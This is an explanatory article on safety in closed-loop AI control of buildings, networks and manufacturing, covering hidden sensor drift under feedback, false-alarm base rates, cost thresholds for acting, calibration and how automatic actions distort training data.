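# Closed-loop AI control in buildings, networks and manufacturing: safety when predictions trigger actions

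## How a prediction becomes a physical action

Closed-loop AI control uses a trained model inside a system that measures a process, acts on it, and measures the result again. Automatic control without AI is much older. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a target, switches the heater on or off, and reads the temperature again. The AI version adds a model between the measurement and the action to estimate something that no sensor measures directly, such as the chance that a motor is about to fail or how stuffy a meeting room will be in ten minutes.

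Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US standards institute NIST counts building automation and door access systems as OT, along with the controllers in factories and power plants.

### The parts of the loop

NIST describes a control loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator arranged around a process. The sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller. The controller compares the value with a setpoint, the target it is set to maintain, and computes a command. The actuator (a valve, motor, breaker or lock) carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures the change.

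A controller that includes a model is best split into two parts, an estimate and a decision rule. The estimate is the model's output, for instance a probability of 0.83 that a bearing fails within a day. The decision rule turns that number into a command, and it may be a single line of ordinary code, such as one that runs the line at half speed when the probability is above 0.8. A person chose that threshold, and a bad choice slows the wrong machines even if the model is good.

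*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) groups these parts into three functions, sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat until the system reaches its goal. The paper uses "control" much more broadly than engineers do (a schoolteacher can have it), but its list of ways a loop can fail applies well to equipment. Sensing can be late or distorted, decisions can be too rigid, and interventions can come at the wrong time or place.

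### A network, a building and a factory

On a computer network, security software monitors activity on an organisation's machines, estimates whether an attacker has taken one over, and cuts that machine off if so. In Microsoft's Defender product, the automatic action "device contain" blocks all communication to and from a suspicious device. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint to automatically isolate compromised devices* describes a related preview feature that disconnects a compromised device but keeps its link to the security service, which the loop needs to get new measurements from the device.

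Both actions respond to a machine that already looks compromised, whereas Microsoft's predictive shielding, parts of which are still in preview, can restrict machines and accounts before they look compromised. During an attack, the software combines the attacker's activity with a map of the organisation's devices, accounts and permissions, predicts the likely next targets, and restricts them. For a user account, it blocks new sessions but lets existing ones continue.

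The building counterpart is a door access system. In NIST's example, a reader sends the badge data to a door controller, an access server checks it, and a control panel unlocks the door or leaves it locked. This is rule-based automation. A predictive version would suspend a badge because a model rated its recent use as suspicious, and the door would then stay locked when the badge holder tried to enter. Isolating a computer from the network has a direct physical effect like this only if the computer runs equipment such as a pump or a production cell.

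In buildings, carbon dioxide (CO2) is the usual proxy for stale air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) control, describes a rule-based system that used CO2 levels to set a damper, the movable plate that regulates airflow in a duct. The damper was 45% open at levels up to 750 parts per million (ppm), 70% open between 750 and 900 ppm, and fully open above that. CO2 peaked at 1,046 ppm, briefly exceeding the Danish workplace authority's threshold of 1,000 ppm.

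That rule acts only after the reading rises, whereas a predictive system would move the damper earlier. *Optimizing Indoor Environmental Quality in Smart Buildings Using Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a system in which room sensors stream temperature, humidity and CO2 readings to a model, the model forecasts the next five minutes, and the HVAC system adjusts ventilation in advance. The study tests only the forecasts, so it provides no evidence about how the airflow control would behave.

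NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes Roper Corp., a GE Appliances plant in Georgia. When a camera there spots an anomaly, such as an oven with the wrong gasket, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to alert staff. When the AI flags a motor that is running hot, the plant schedules a repair instead. A halted line costs the company $300 to $500 a minute, so a ten-minute stop for a fault that has not happened yet would cost $3,000 to $5,000. A plant that let the fault prediction slow the line automatically would be going one step further than Roper.

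### One room, step by step

Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, built a simulated building in which the timing of the loop is easy to follow. The controller is a plain threshold rule and the data are synthetic, so this is ordinary automation and not evidence about AI or any real building. Every 15 minutes the controller takes the latest reading, and if it is 1,000 ppm or more, ventilation runs at 1.8 times the normal rate for the next interval. Leaving out random noise, the CO2 level $C$ then moves part of the way toward $C^\star$, the level at which it would eventually settle:

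$$C_t = C_{t-1} + \alpha\,(C^\star_t - C_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha = 1 - e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the 15-minute step and $\tau$ is the time constant, the time a process takes to complete about 63% of its response to a change. Saad Saoud sets $\tau$ to 45 minutes, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.28.

Suppose a room would settle at 1,320 ppm under normal ventilation and at 920 ppm with the boost. A reading of 1,040 at 10:00 switches the boost on. At 10:15 the level is 1,006, still over the threshold. At 10:30 it is 982 and the boost goes off. By 10:45 it is 1,078, higher than at the start, and the boost comes back on. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the cycle will continue for as long as the people stay. The damper rule in the real installation had a 100 ppm gap between switching up and switching down, which prevents this repeated switching. In the imagined room, the same gap would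 leave the boost running.

A forecast would help somewhat. With a 45-minute time constant, a boost that starts five minutes early has delivered only about a tenth of its effect by the time the old rule would have started it. Even with perfect readings, the boost cut the share of readings above 1,000 ppm only from 48% to 41% in the simulation, and it raised energy use by about an eighth.

### Layers of control

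Between a model and a valve there are usually other controllers. At the bottom, each local controller holds one quantity at its setpoint. In buildings and industry this is typically a PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. (Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that HVAC engineers mostly leave the rate term unused, because buildings respond slowly.)

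Supervisory control is the layer above the local controllers. It adjusts their setpoints, and they move the actuators. One changed setpoint can set off a chain of movements. If the supervisory layer raises the airflow target for a meeting room, the room's controller opens its damper, the pressure in the duct drops, the fan controller speeds up the fan to restore the pressure, and in winter the heating valve opens further to warm the extra outdoor air.

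Interlocks are separate from both layers. They use fixed logic to block or stop an action when a dangerous condition is present, whatever the setpoints are. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites also install a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. NIST describes these systems as often fully independent of the ordinary control system, so they keep working if it fails.

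AI can act at several points in this stack. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues identify four uses of reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control policy by trial and feedback. The software can tune an existing PID controller, replace it, work with model predictive control (which plans moves ahead using a model of the building), or generate setpoints and schedules for lower-level controllers. The physical loop is the same in all four, but they differ in how directly the software's output reaches the equipment. Software that writes setpoints still has a local controller beneath it to smooth out its moves, while software that replaces the PID controller drives the valve itself.

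CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) groups typical AI uses by the levels of the Purdue model, a common scheme for dividing industrial networks into layers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued the voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
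| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Large language models and AI agents for workflows; threat detection across office and plant data |

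The list places models near direct control only at Level 1. At Levels 2 and 3, they alert, forecast and recommend. The list is a year old and gives examples of established and potential uses, not a survey of what plants run. Roper's hot motor fits it well, but Roper's camera does not, because it stops the line instead of alerting someone who could. Network isolation is also hard to place, because the software belongs to the business levels but the computer it cuts off may supervise a production line.

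### From recommendation to command

In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. In approval-gated mode, the system prepares the command but sends it only after a person approves it. In automatic mode, the system sends the command itself. One site can use all three modes on different machines.

Google's data centres moved from advice to automatic control in the 2010s. Operators there had been using an AI system that recommended cooling settings. According to DeepMind (2018), Google's AI laboratory, they had learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, a problem any advisory system can have. Its closed-loop replacement took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predicted the energy efficiency and temperature that would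 follow from each proposed action. The system then chose the actions that used the least energy within its safety constraints. In this supervisory arrangement, the data centre's local control system checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before applying them.

A bad forecast shown on a screen can do damage only if a person acts on it, and an operator who doubts it can ignore it. In automatic operation, the equipment acts on the forecast unless somebody intervenes, so by the time anyone doubts it, the fan has sped up or the line has slowed. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

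Acting on a forecast also makes the forecast harder to check. If a model predicts stale air and the fans speed up in time to prevent it, the later readings look much like those after a false alarm. The same is true when the system slows a motor and the motor doesn't fail. A plant can compare a forecast it ignored with what happened the next day, but once forecasts trigger actions, it needs another comparison, such as a good model of what would have happened without the action.

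### Ordinary harm

A wrong command in a building usually does undramatic damage, but restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't undo it. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of damage. The first is wasted energy, as when a system heats and cools at the same time. The second is discomfort, such as flickering lights or swinging temperatures. These bring complaints and a loss of trust that outlasts the fault, so operators often switch the system off. The third is equipment wear, because rapid setpoint changes and constant actuator movement put mechanical and thermal stress on the plant and shorten its life. The imagined meeting room, where the fan steps up and down all morning, is a mild case.

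Zech and colleagues think critical failures in buildings, such as frozen pipes or equipment fires, are rare because a building's mass buffers temperature changes, interlocks prevent dangerous states, and building codes require protective measures. This reasoning is sound for heating, but it is based on experience from two ongoing Austrian projects, not on a count of incidents, and the researchers say they used no formal empirical method. In one of the projects, controllers had looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and reality was larger than expected when the team deployed them in a university building.

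Their evidence also covers only HVAC and lighting. They say many of the same challenges apply to access control, a neighbouring field, and they extend the argument to manufacturing by analogy. The claim that serious failures are rare is harder to extend to other systems, because it depends largely on how slowly a heated building responds. Locking a door or blocking a network connection takes effect at once, with no thermal mass to limit the effect of a mistake.

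## Faulty readings inside a feedback loop

The loops described so far act on sensor readings, which can be wrong. A sensor has a bias when its readings are off by a steady amount, and it drifts when that bias grows over time. Neither is unusual. Zech and colleagues list drifting calibration and sensors that fail silently among the everyday problems with building data. When a reading is only displayed, drift is fairly easy to notice because the reading moves away from its usual value. Under automatic control, the controller mostly keeps the reading near that value, which pushes the actual process off target.

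### Why the display stays on target

A timber kiln dries boards in warm air. The air has to stay fairly humid, because otherwise the surface of a board dries and shrinks well before its core does, and the wood cracks. Suppose an operator sets a kiln to 60% relative humidity, and a controller opens the vents when the reading is above 60% and closes them when it is below. Over several batches the humidity sensor drifts upwards until it reads 8 points high. Each time the drift pushes the reading above 60%, the controller opens the vents further until the reading returns to 60%, which makes the air drier. By the end, the display still shows 60% while the wood dries at 52%.

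If $x$ is the true humidity, $b$ the bias and $r$ the setpoint, the sensor reads $y = x + b$. A controller that holds $y$ at $r$ therefore holds the air at

$$x = r - b$$

A sensor that read 8 points low would put the air at 68%, and the wood would dry too slowly.

The cancellation is this complete only when the controller corrects for accumulated error, as PID controllers normally do. A controller that responds to the present error alone leaves a trace of the fault on the screen. Let $K$ be the number of points by which it raises the humidity for each point the reading falls short, and $x_0$ the humidity it would produce with no error at all, so that $x = x_0 + K(r - y)$. Putting $y = x + b$ into this and solving gives

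$$x = \frac{x_0 + Kr}{1+K} - \frac{K}{1+K}\,b, \qquad y = \frac{x_0 + Kr}{1+K} + \frac{1}{1+K}\,b$$

For a sensor that drifts 8 points high, the result is:

| Control | Change on the display | Change in the air |
|---|---|---|
| None ($K = 0$) | +8 points | 0 |
| Present error only, $K = 9$ | +0.8 | −7.2 |
| Accumulated error too | 0 | −8 |

The better a controller holds its setpoint, the less of a sensor fault reaches the screen and the more of it reaches the wood.

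The actuators still show some evidence of the fault. In the example, the vents are open wider than they should be. But the vents also move in normal operation, because timber gives off less water as it dries. To spot the fault this way, an operator would have to know how far open the vents should be at that hour of that batch.

Adding a predictive model doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty sensor. If the sensor reads 60% when the true humidity is 52%, a model that forecasts the next hour's humidity will predict 60%, and its forecasts will appear accurate. Anomaly detection software that checks only the humidity signal will find nothing wrong. Retraining the model on weeks of this data would teach it to associate 60% humidity with vent positions that actually produce 52%.

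A drifting sensor pushes the humidity off target by the amount of the drift, but a frozen sensor sets no such limit on the error. If the reading sticks at 58% when the setpoint is 60%, the controller keeps increasing its correction for a 2-point shortfall that never closes. It ends up with the vents shut and any steam supply fully open, and the humidity rises until the equipment can do no more. If the reading sticks at exactly 60%, the controller makes no correction, and the humidity varies with the weather and the load.

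### The RISE dryer trial

In November 2026 Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics trade paper, reported a trial at the research institute RISE that resembles the kiln example. AI agents, meaning programs that can use tools and take several steps on their own, had to monitor a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to show wrong values, and none of the models identified the fault. The false readings damaged the simulated timber, and no alarm went off.

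Feedback may have hidden the drift, but that would require a controller in the simulator to have held the humidity at the false reading. The newspaper's account doesn't draw this conclusion, though the damage suggests that something acted on the readings. The agents may also have had nothing to compare the sensor with, in which case no model could have found the fault. The account names no models and gives neither the number of runs nor the size of the drift, so the trial is weak evidence about what AI agents in general can detect. It is better evidence of how a plant can lose product without any alarm going off.

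Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, emphasizes that an agent's tools determine how good it is, by controlling what it can see, and how dangerous it is, by controlling what it can do. RISE's remedy is to add descriptions to the data, stating what each sensor measures, where it is, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber dryer but a serious fault in a cooling system, and an agent can't tell which it is looking at from the number alone. The descriptions would catch many mistakes, though probably not the one in the kiln, where 60% is an entirely reasonable value. The work is at an early stage. The trial is part of OTTO, a project that RISE coordinates until April 2029 with SEK 11.82 million from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

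Diagnosis is hard for AI agents even when the sensors work correctly. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested 12 language models on a simulated machine modelled on an espresso maker, with eight sensors and nine possible faults. The models saw all the sensor readings before their first guess and could run more tests after a wrong one. The best model's first guess was right 61% of the time. Three open-weight models managed 13 to 15%, barely better than guessing at random.

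The hardest faults required reasoning across several quantities. For example, scale in the pipes raises resistance, which lowers the flow and leaves less coffee in the cup. Finding a drifting sensor takes the same kind of reasoning, but the agent must also be willing to doubt one of its inputs. The agents in that test also knew that their job was to find a fault, whereas the RISE agents had to notice one during routine supervision. But the newest models tested, such as GPT 5.4 and Claude 5 Sonnet, were no longer the strongest available by late 2026, so the scores probably underestimate what current models can do.

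McCabe and colleagues found that when a model's first guesses varied from one attempt to the next, it needed 4.85 turns on average to find the fault, compared with 2.46 when they agreed. An operator could therefore ask several times and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement is less informative when every attempt relies on the same faulty display.

### A humidity reading of 0%

The other case comes from a real plant. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) describe an air-handling system at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies a test chamber with very dry air, as industrial dry rooms require. Its operating journal records a "stop cascade" at low airflow, triggered when the humidity reading for air returning from the chamber stayed at 0%. Joo and Kim don't explain how that reading led to the stops or what losses the stops caused. The incident is best read as a failure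 of conventional automation, because the plant runs on an ordinary programmable controller and the study's AI agents were given the incident only afterwards, as a diagnosis exercise on recorded data.

A reading of 0% humidity would be an obvious fault in an office, but this plant mostly operates below 5%, where relative humidity sensors are unreliable and a zero is close to what the display normally shows. The plant's operating rules give preference to sensors that measure the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense. One lesson in the journal is that the drying unit can run an abnormal cycle while a status flag shows normal operation.

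The diagnosis exercise gives some support to RISE's plan of describing the data. Joo and Kim tested four open-weight models on nine tasks from the plant's records and counted how often they avoided the most tempting misreading. Replacing raw controller addresses with names and units raised that rate by about 55 percentage points. Adding text that described each sensor's known faults, the links between machines, and past lessons raised it further, from 60.5% to 80.2%.

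Most of that last gain came from tasks where the text already contained the answer. In the stop cascade, agents earned full marks for naming the stuck humidity reading when the lesson was in their instructions, but a third of the marks when it was only in a journal they could search, which they seldom did. So the descriptions work well for faults that somebody has already found and written down, which by definition excludes the hidden drift in a kiln.

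### Defences and their limits

To expose a hidden fault, an operator needs a measurement that the controller isn't holding at its target, and the usual way to get one is to add sensors. Suppose the kiln has two sensors, one correct and one reading 8 points high, and the controller holds their average at 60%. The air settles at 56%, and the displays read 56% and 64%. The error is still half what it would be with the faulty sensor alone, but the 8-point gap shows that one sensor is wrong, though not which one. With three sensors, one of them faulty, and a controller that uses the middle value, the air stays at 60% and the faulty sensor reads 68%.

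This works only if the sensors fail separately. Three sensors of the same make in the same hot, dusty air can drift together. In the Korean plant, three relative humidity sensors would all be unreliable below 5%, so a dew-point sensor, which uses a different measuring principle, is more useful than a duplicate. Sensors in different corners of a kiln also give different readings even when they work correctly, so the software must tolerate some gap, and drift within that gap goes undetected. Choosing the size of the gap is part of setting alarm thresholds.

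Instruments outside the loop can also help detect a faulty reading at no extra cost. The Korean chamber has a dew-point transmitter that reads high, so the operators don't base judgments on it. If its offset is steady, a change in the gap between it and the return-air transmitter would still be a sign of trouble, though Joo and Kim don't report anyone using it this way. The plant also meters each device's electricity use, and a humidifier that draws less power than usual in similar conditions is a clue. Kiln operators can weigh sample boards, which lose water too fast if the air is too dry. But people rarely calibrate instruments they don't use, and sample boards show a problem only after some of the drying has gone wrong.

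Balance checks use physics in place of a duplicate sensor. Water that leaves the wood must leave the kiln in the exhaust air, so the wood's weight loss should match the water the exhaust removes. Suppose a kiln at 50 °C exhausts 1,000 kg of dry air an hour and draws in air carrying 8 g of water per kilogram. If the humidity sensor displays 60% when the true humidity is 52%, the exhaust calculation gives about 41 kg of water an hour, while scales under the load would show the wood losing about 34 kg. That gap of 7 kg an hour is hard to miss. If the sensor has drifted by only 3 points, though, the gap is under 3 kg an hour, and an airflow meter that is off by 10% could account for all of it.

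Joo and Kim's description of their plant includes two such consistency checks and 16 quantities calculated from measured ones, with the unproven assumptions behind each calculation. Six of the calculated quantities depend on flow sensors whose re-verification is pending, and four on an assumed atmospheric pressure. When a balance fails to close, the fault could therefore lie in any of several sensors or assumptions. None of the study's tasks required a calculated quantity, so it provides no evidence on whether AI agents can use these checks. Balances also hold only once stored heat and moisture have settled or the software has averaged over their changes. Zech and colleagues note that timestamps in buildings may not align, which can create a false gap.

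The last common defence is a fallback rule for missing or stale data. If the newest reading is too old, or hasn't changed for longer than is normal, the controller stops using it and either holds its last command or switches to a simpler control method. The age limit depends on the process's time constant. The temperature of the Korean chamber has a time constant of about three hours, so only about 8% of a disturbance's effect appears within 15 minutes, and a 15-minute gap in the data is tolerable. In live runs with AI agents, the dew point in the same plant entered a new target band within 15 to 21 minutes of a command, so a 15-minute gap would be far too long for that loop.

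Such a rule would catch a dead sensor, unless the software replaces the missing reading with a zero and passes it on as a measurement. It would also catch a frozen sensor, except where a constant reading is normal. It would not catch drift, because a drifting sensor keeps sending fresh and plausible values. If the simpler controller reads the same sensor as the AI it replaces, the wood will keep drying at 52% after the AI is switched off.

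### Falsified readings

An attacker who can alter sensor readings can cause the same effects as an accidental fault without gaining permission to command the equipment, because the controller acts on the false measurements. Attackers can also exploit protective automation. A faked sign of intrusion can make security software disconnect a healthy computer from the network, and a faked overheating value can stop a production line that has nothing wrong with it. In both cases, the protective response causes the harm while working as designed. Independent sensors and balance checks make such attacks harder, since the attacker has to falsify several measurements consistently, but they help little if all the readings travel over one network that the attacker already controls. Turning off the protective response is a poor solution because some of the alarms will be real.

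## Deciding when a risk estimate justifies acting

Even with sound sensors and no attacker, most alarms about a rare fault can be false. Suppose a factory's machines run for 10,000 hours in total, and a fault is developing in 20 of those hours. A detector checks each machine once an hour, catches 90% of the faulty hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the healthy ones. That gives 18 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 15% of the alarms are real.

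The 20 hours in 10,000 are the base rate, the share of cases in which the fault is present at all. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of faults the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$p = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Catching every fault would raise $p$ only to 17%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 64%. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.8% of hours. CISA advises operators to find out how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

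The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on how often a system makes decisions. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) bases its limit on a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or about 2,880 times a day. At that frequency, a rate of 0.1% means roughly three false alarms a day, and 1% means roughly 29. The factory detector decides once an hour, so at 1% each machine gets a false alarm about every four days.

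### The threshold for acting

An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be worth acting on. Let $L$ be the loss if the fault runs its course, $e$ the share of that loss that an action averts, and $C$ the cost of the action, which the plant pays whether or not the fault is real. Without the action, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, the expected loss is $p(1-e)L + C$. Acting is cheaper when

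$$p\,e\,L > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Suppose a breakdown costs 100,000 dollars. Slowing the line costs 2,000 dollars and averts half the loss, so it is worth doing when the probability of a breakdown is above 4%. Stopping the line costs 20,000 dollars, equivalent to 40 to 67 minutes of halted production at Roper's rates, and averts 90% of the loss, so it is worth doing only above about 22%. The same alarm therefore justifies slowing the line but not stopping it. Over the 10,000 hours, slowing at all 118 alarms would save a net 664,000 dollars, while stopping at all of them would leave the factory 740,000 dollars worse off than having no detector.

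The earlier bearing rule, which halves the line's speed above a probability of 0.8, would suit these figures only if slowing the line cost 40,000. In practice, $C$ also has to include any other disruption from the slower line and the operator attention taken up by false alarms. If a fault could injure someone, the decision should be based on fixed safety limits, not a comparison of average costs.

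The share averted, $e$, is usually the hardest of these numbers to know. If slowing averted 5% of the loss instead of 50%, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%. The share averted also shrinks when the alarm comes late. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that warn when a robot's attempt at a simulated task is heading for failure. In one of its two main tests, the monitor caught 88% of the failures, but on average only after the robot had already taken 133 steps. Because interrupting good attempts also does harm, the monitor's false-alarm rate had to be below about 1% for its warnings to do more good than harm, and the actual rate was 7.25%. In the other test, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

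### Slowing, stopping or looking first

When several actions are available, the best one has to beat the milder ones as well as doing nothing. With the factory's figures, the expected gain per alarm is:

| Probability of a fault | Slowing (dollars) | Stopping (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1,000 | −18,200 |
| 15% | +5,500 | −6,500 |
| 30% | +13,000 | +7,000 |
| 60% | +28,000 | +34,000 |

At a 30% risk, stopping the line is better than doing nothing but worse than slowing it. Stopping costs 18,000 more than slowing and averts another 40% of the loss, so it is worth the extra cost only when the risk is above 45%. A system that stopped the line at a 22% risk would stop it too often.

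Inspecting first is often better than stopping or slowing immediately. If a technician can tell at once whether the fault is real, the plant stops only for real faults. Each of those stops saves 70,000, because it averts a loss of 90,000 and costs 20,000. If 15% of alarms are real, the average saving is 10,500 per alarm before the cost of inspection, compared with 5,500 for slowing. Inspection is therefore the best response if it costs less than about 5,000 and there is time to do it before the fault causes damage.

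A graded response should also account for what happens after the first step. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a fixed plan that Microsoft's Azure cloud once used for servers it expected to fail. Azure closed the server to new work, tried to move customers' virtual machines elsewhere, waited seven days, then forced the remaining ones to move and sent the server for repair. A week without trouble is evidence that the server may not fail, but the plan did not take this into account, so customers on servers that were still healthy were disrupted unnecessarily.

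### Repeated alarms

A second alarm an hour after the first should raise the probability of a fault, but the amount depends on what causes the false alarms. A heavy job that makes a healthy motor run hot will probably still be running an hour later, so it could trigger both alarms. If false alarms repeat half the time and true ones 95% of the time, the second alarm raises the probability from 15% to only about 26%. If the alarms were independent given the motor's condition, the second would raise it to 94%, because an alarm is 90 times as likely in a faulty hour as in a healthy one and each alarm would multiply the odds of a fault by 90.

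In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two rules for limiting alerts from software that predicts failures of GPUs, the processors that run AI models, at ByteDance. A persistence rule raises an alert only when several of the latest scores exceed the threshold. A cooldown rule then suppresses further alerts for the same GPU and fault. For one type of memory fault, removing the persistence rule raised the share of failures caught from 42% to 69%, but the share of alerts that were real fell from 61% to 29%. Removing the cooldown worsened overall results for all four faults tested. In a closed loop, a cooldown also keeps one lasting condition from repeatedly triggering the same action.

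### Calibration

The rule for acting requires a probability, but many models output scores that look like probabilities and aren't calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 15% of the cases to which it assigns a 15% probability turn out to be faults.

Training data often distorts risk estimates. Because faults are rare, developers may train a model on a set in which half the examples are faulty. Such a model would assign a 99% probability to the factory alarm that is real 15% of the time. A system that acted on that estimate would stop the line at every alarm, which is the policy that loses 740,000 dollars. Developers can correct the error by rescaling the output to the true base rate, if they know it.

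Other errors can be found only by grouping past predictions by value and comparing each group with what happened. If 18 of 118 alarms were real, the true share of real alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%. That whole range is well above the 4% threshold for slowing, but its top end is just above 22%, the point at which stopping becomes better than doing nothing. For cases like this, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) proposes extra diagnostics whenever an uncertain prediction falls near a threshold.

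Settings that work in one plant may not work in another. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026), which draws on one company's polymer plants, reports that a criterion for retraining the model could be too sensitive or too lenient at another plant because equipment age, material suppliers and surrounding conditions differ. The company keeps separate settings for each plant and calibrates them on that plant's early production data.

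### False-alarm rates in practice

In one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, ByteDance's deployed system raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. The false alerts were 20% of the total, or at most about one per thousand GPUs. Sun and colleagues say the team deliberately set the threshold high because each false alert means moving work to other machines, running diagnostics and inspecting hardware by hand. They don't report how many failures the system missed because the total number is confidential. In their offline tests, results varied widely by fault, and only 22% of alerts for unexplained power errors were real.

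*Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) tested a prototype on 50 production runs from a cheese factory, 24 of which were defective. Of its 21 alarms, 17 (81%) were correct. That is similar to ByteDance's figure, but it depends on how common defects are. The prototype flagged 4 of the 26 good runs, so if only 2% of runs were defective and its error rates stayed the same, about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

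The best figures come from field and controlled tests on railway point machines, the motors that move the rails at a junction. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that more than 99.99% of alarms were real, with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. If both numbers are exactly at those limits, about half the test cases must have been faults. At the factory's base rate of 0.2%, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would still make about 95% of alarms real.

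Ordinary rule-based monitoring does much worse. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier. It puts the share of informative alarms from current systems, which use thresholds that analysts set for each component, below 20%. Uninformative alarms aren't always false, but the analysts wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors.

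### How acting spoils the evidence

All these checks compare predictions with outcomes, but an automatic action changes the outcome, as with the slowed motor that then doesn't fail. Researchers call this performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them, which makes the prediction less accurate, as intended. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) links the effect to predictions about people. The same problem arises with machines once a forecast triggers an action, because a bearing reacts to a slower line even though it doesn't react to the forecast itself.

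If slowing the factory line prevented half of the faults, the records would contain 9 breakdowns after 118 alarms, a rate of about 8% instead of 15%. A model retrained on these records would estimate the risk at about half its true value. This would do no immediate harm, because 8% is still above the 4% threshold for slowing the line. But for a weaker warning sign with a true risk of 6%, the recorded rate would be 3%, so the retrained model would leave the line at full speed. The breakdown rate would then return to 6%, and the next retraining would bring the slowing back.

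A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces leaves it unchanged. The factory model is stable because when it predicts an 8% risk, the system slows the line, and 8% of the alarms end in breakdowns. Its predictions look accurate, but the rule for acting needs the risk if nobody acts, which is 15%. Kehrenberg and colleagues also define performatively optimal models, which have the lowest error on the data they produce. These don't solve the factory's problem either, because their error is still measured against outcomes that the action has changed.

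The opposite mistake is to record every alarm as a real fault, so that the model learns from its own false alarms. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites work showing that relying too heavily on a model raises its false-positive rate if the model later trains on data it made predictions about.

A Microsoft study, *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tracked models that predict server failures in Azure and that the company retrained every week. Their F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, fell from 78% to 57% over four periods. Some of that drop may reflect changes in the servers, but a separate five-week test showed the effect of the training labels more clearly. Models retrained on the true outcomes averaged 72.5%. Models retrained without the servers that Azure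 had acted on averaged 62.2%, because leaving those servers out removes the failures that the model had predicted correctly and keeps the ones it missed.

Models that estimate the time to failure have a related problem. When a plant replaces a bearing before it fails, it knows only that the bearing would have lasted longer than it did. Statisticians call such a record censored, and *RULSurv* (2024) warns that ignoring censored records can bias the estimates. Suppose one bearing fails at 4,000 hours and the plant removes two healthy ones at 6,000. Dropping the two gives an average life of 4,000 hours and counting them as failures gives 5,333, but the true average is higher than both. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) points out that repairs also distort the data, because if a technician repairs a machine and it fails later, the recorded time to failure is misleading for all the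 readings before the repair.

Removing bearings early also loses data from the end of their lives, which matters most for prediction. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates that if a plant observes only the first half of each unit's life, and wear accelerates as it typically does in bearings, it needs 32 times as many records to learn as much as it would from complete ones. If it observes the first 60%, it needs 13 times as many. These figures depend heavily on the wear pattern. For exponential wear, the first 60% retains 96% of the information.

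### Getting the evidence back

The simplest remedy is to inspect the equipment after each action. ByteDance moves work off a suspect machine, then runs diagnostics and stress tests, and engineers check the hardware. It repairs machines with confirmed faults and returns the rest to service or keeps them under observation. For most alarms, these checks show whether there was a fault without letting the machine fail. But inspecting only after alarms doesn't find faults the model missed, and an inspector who finds a worn bearing can't tell whether it would have failed that day or in six months.

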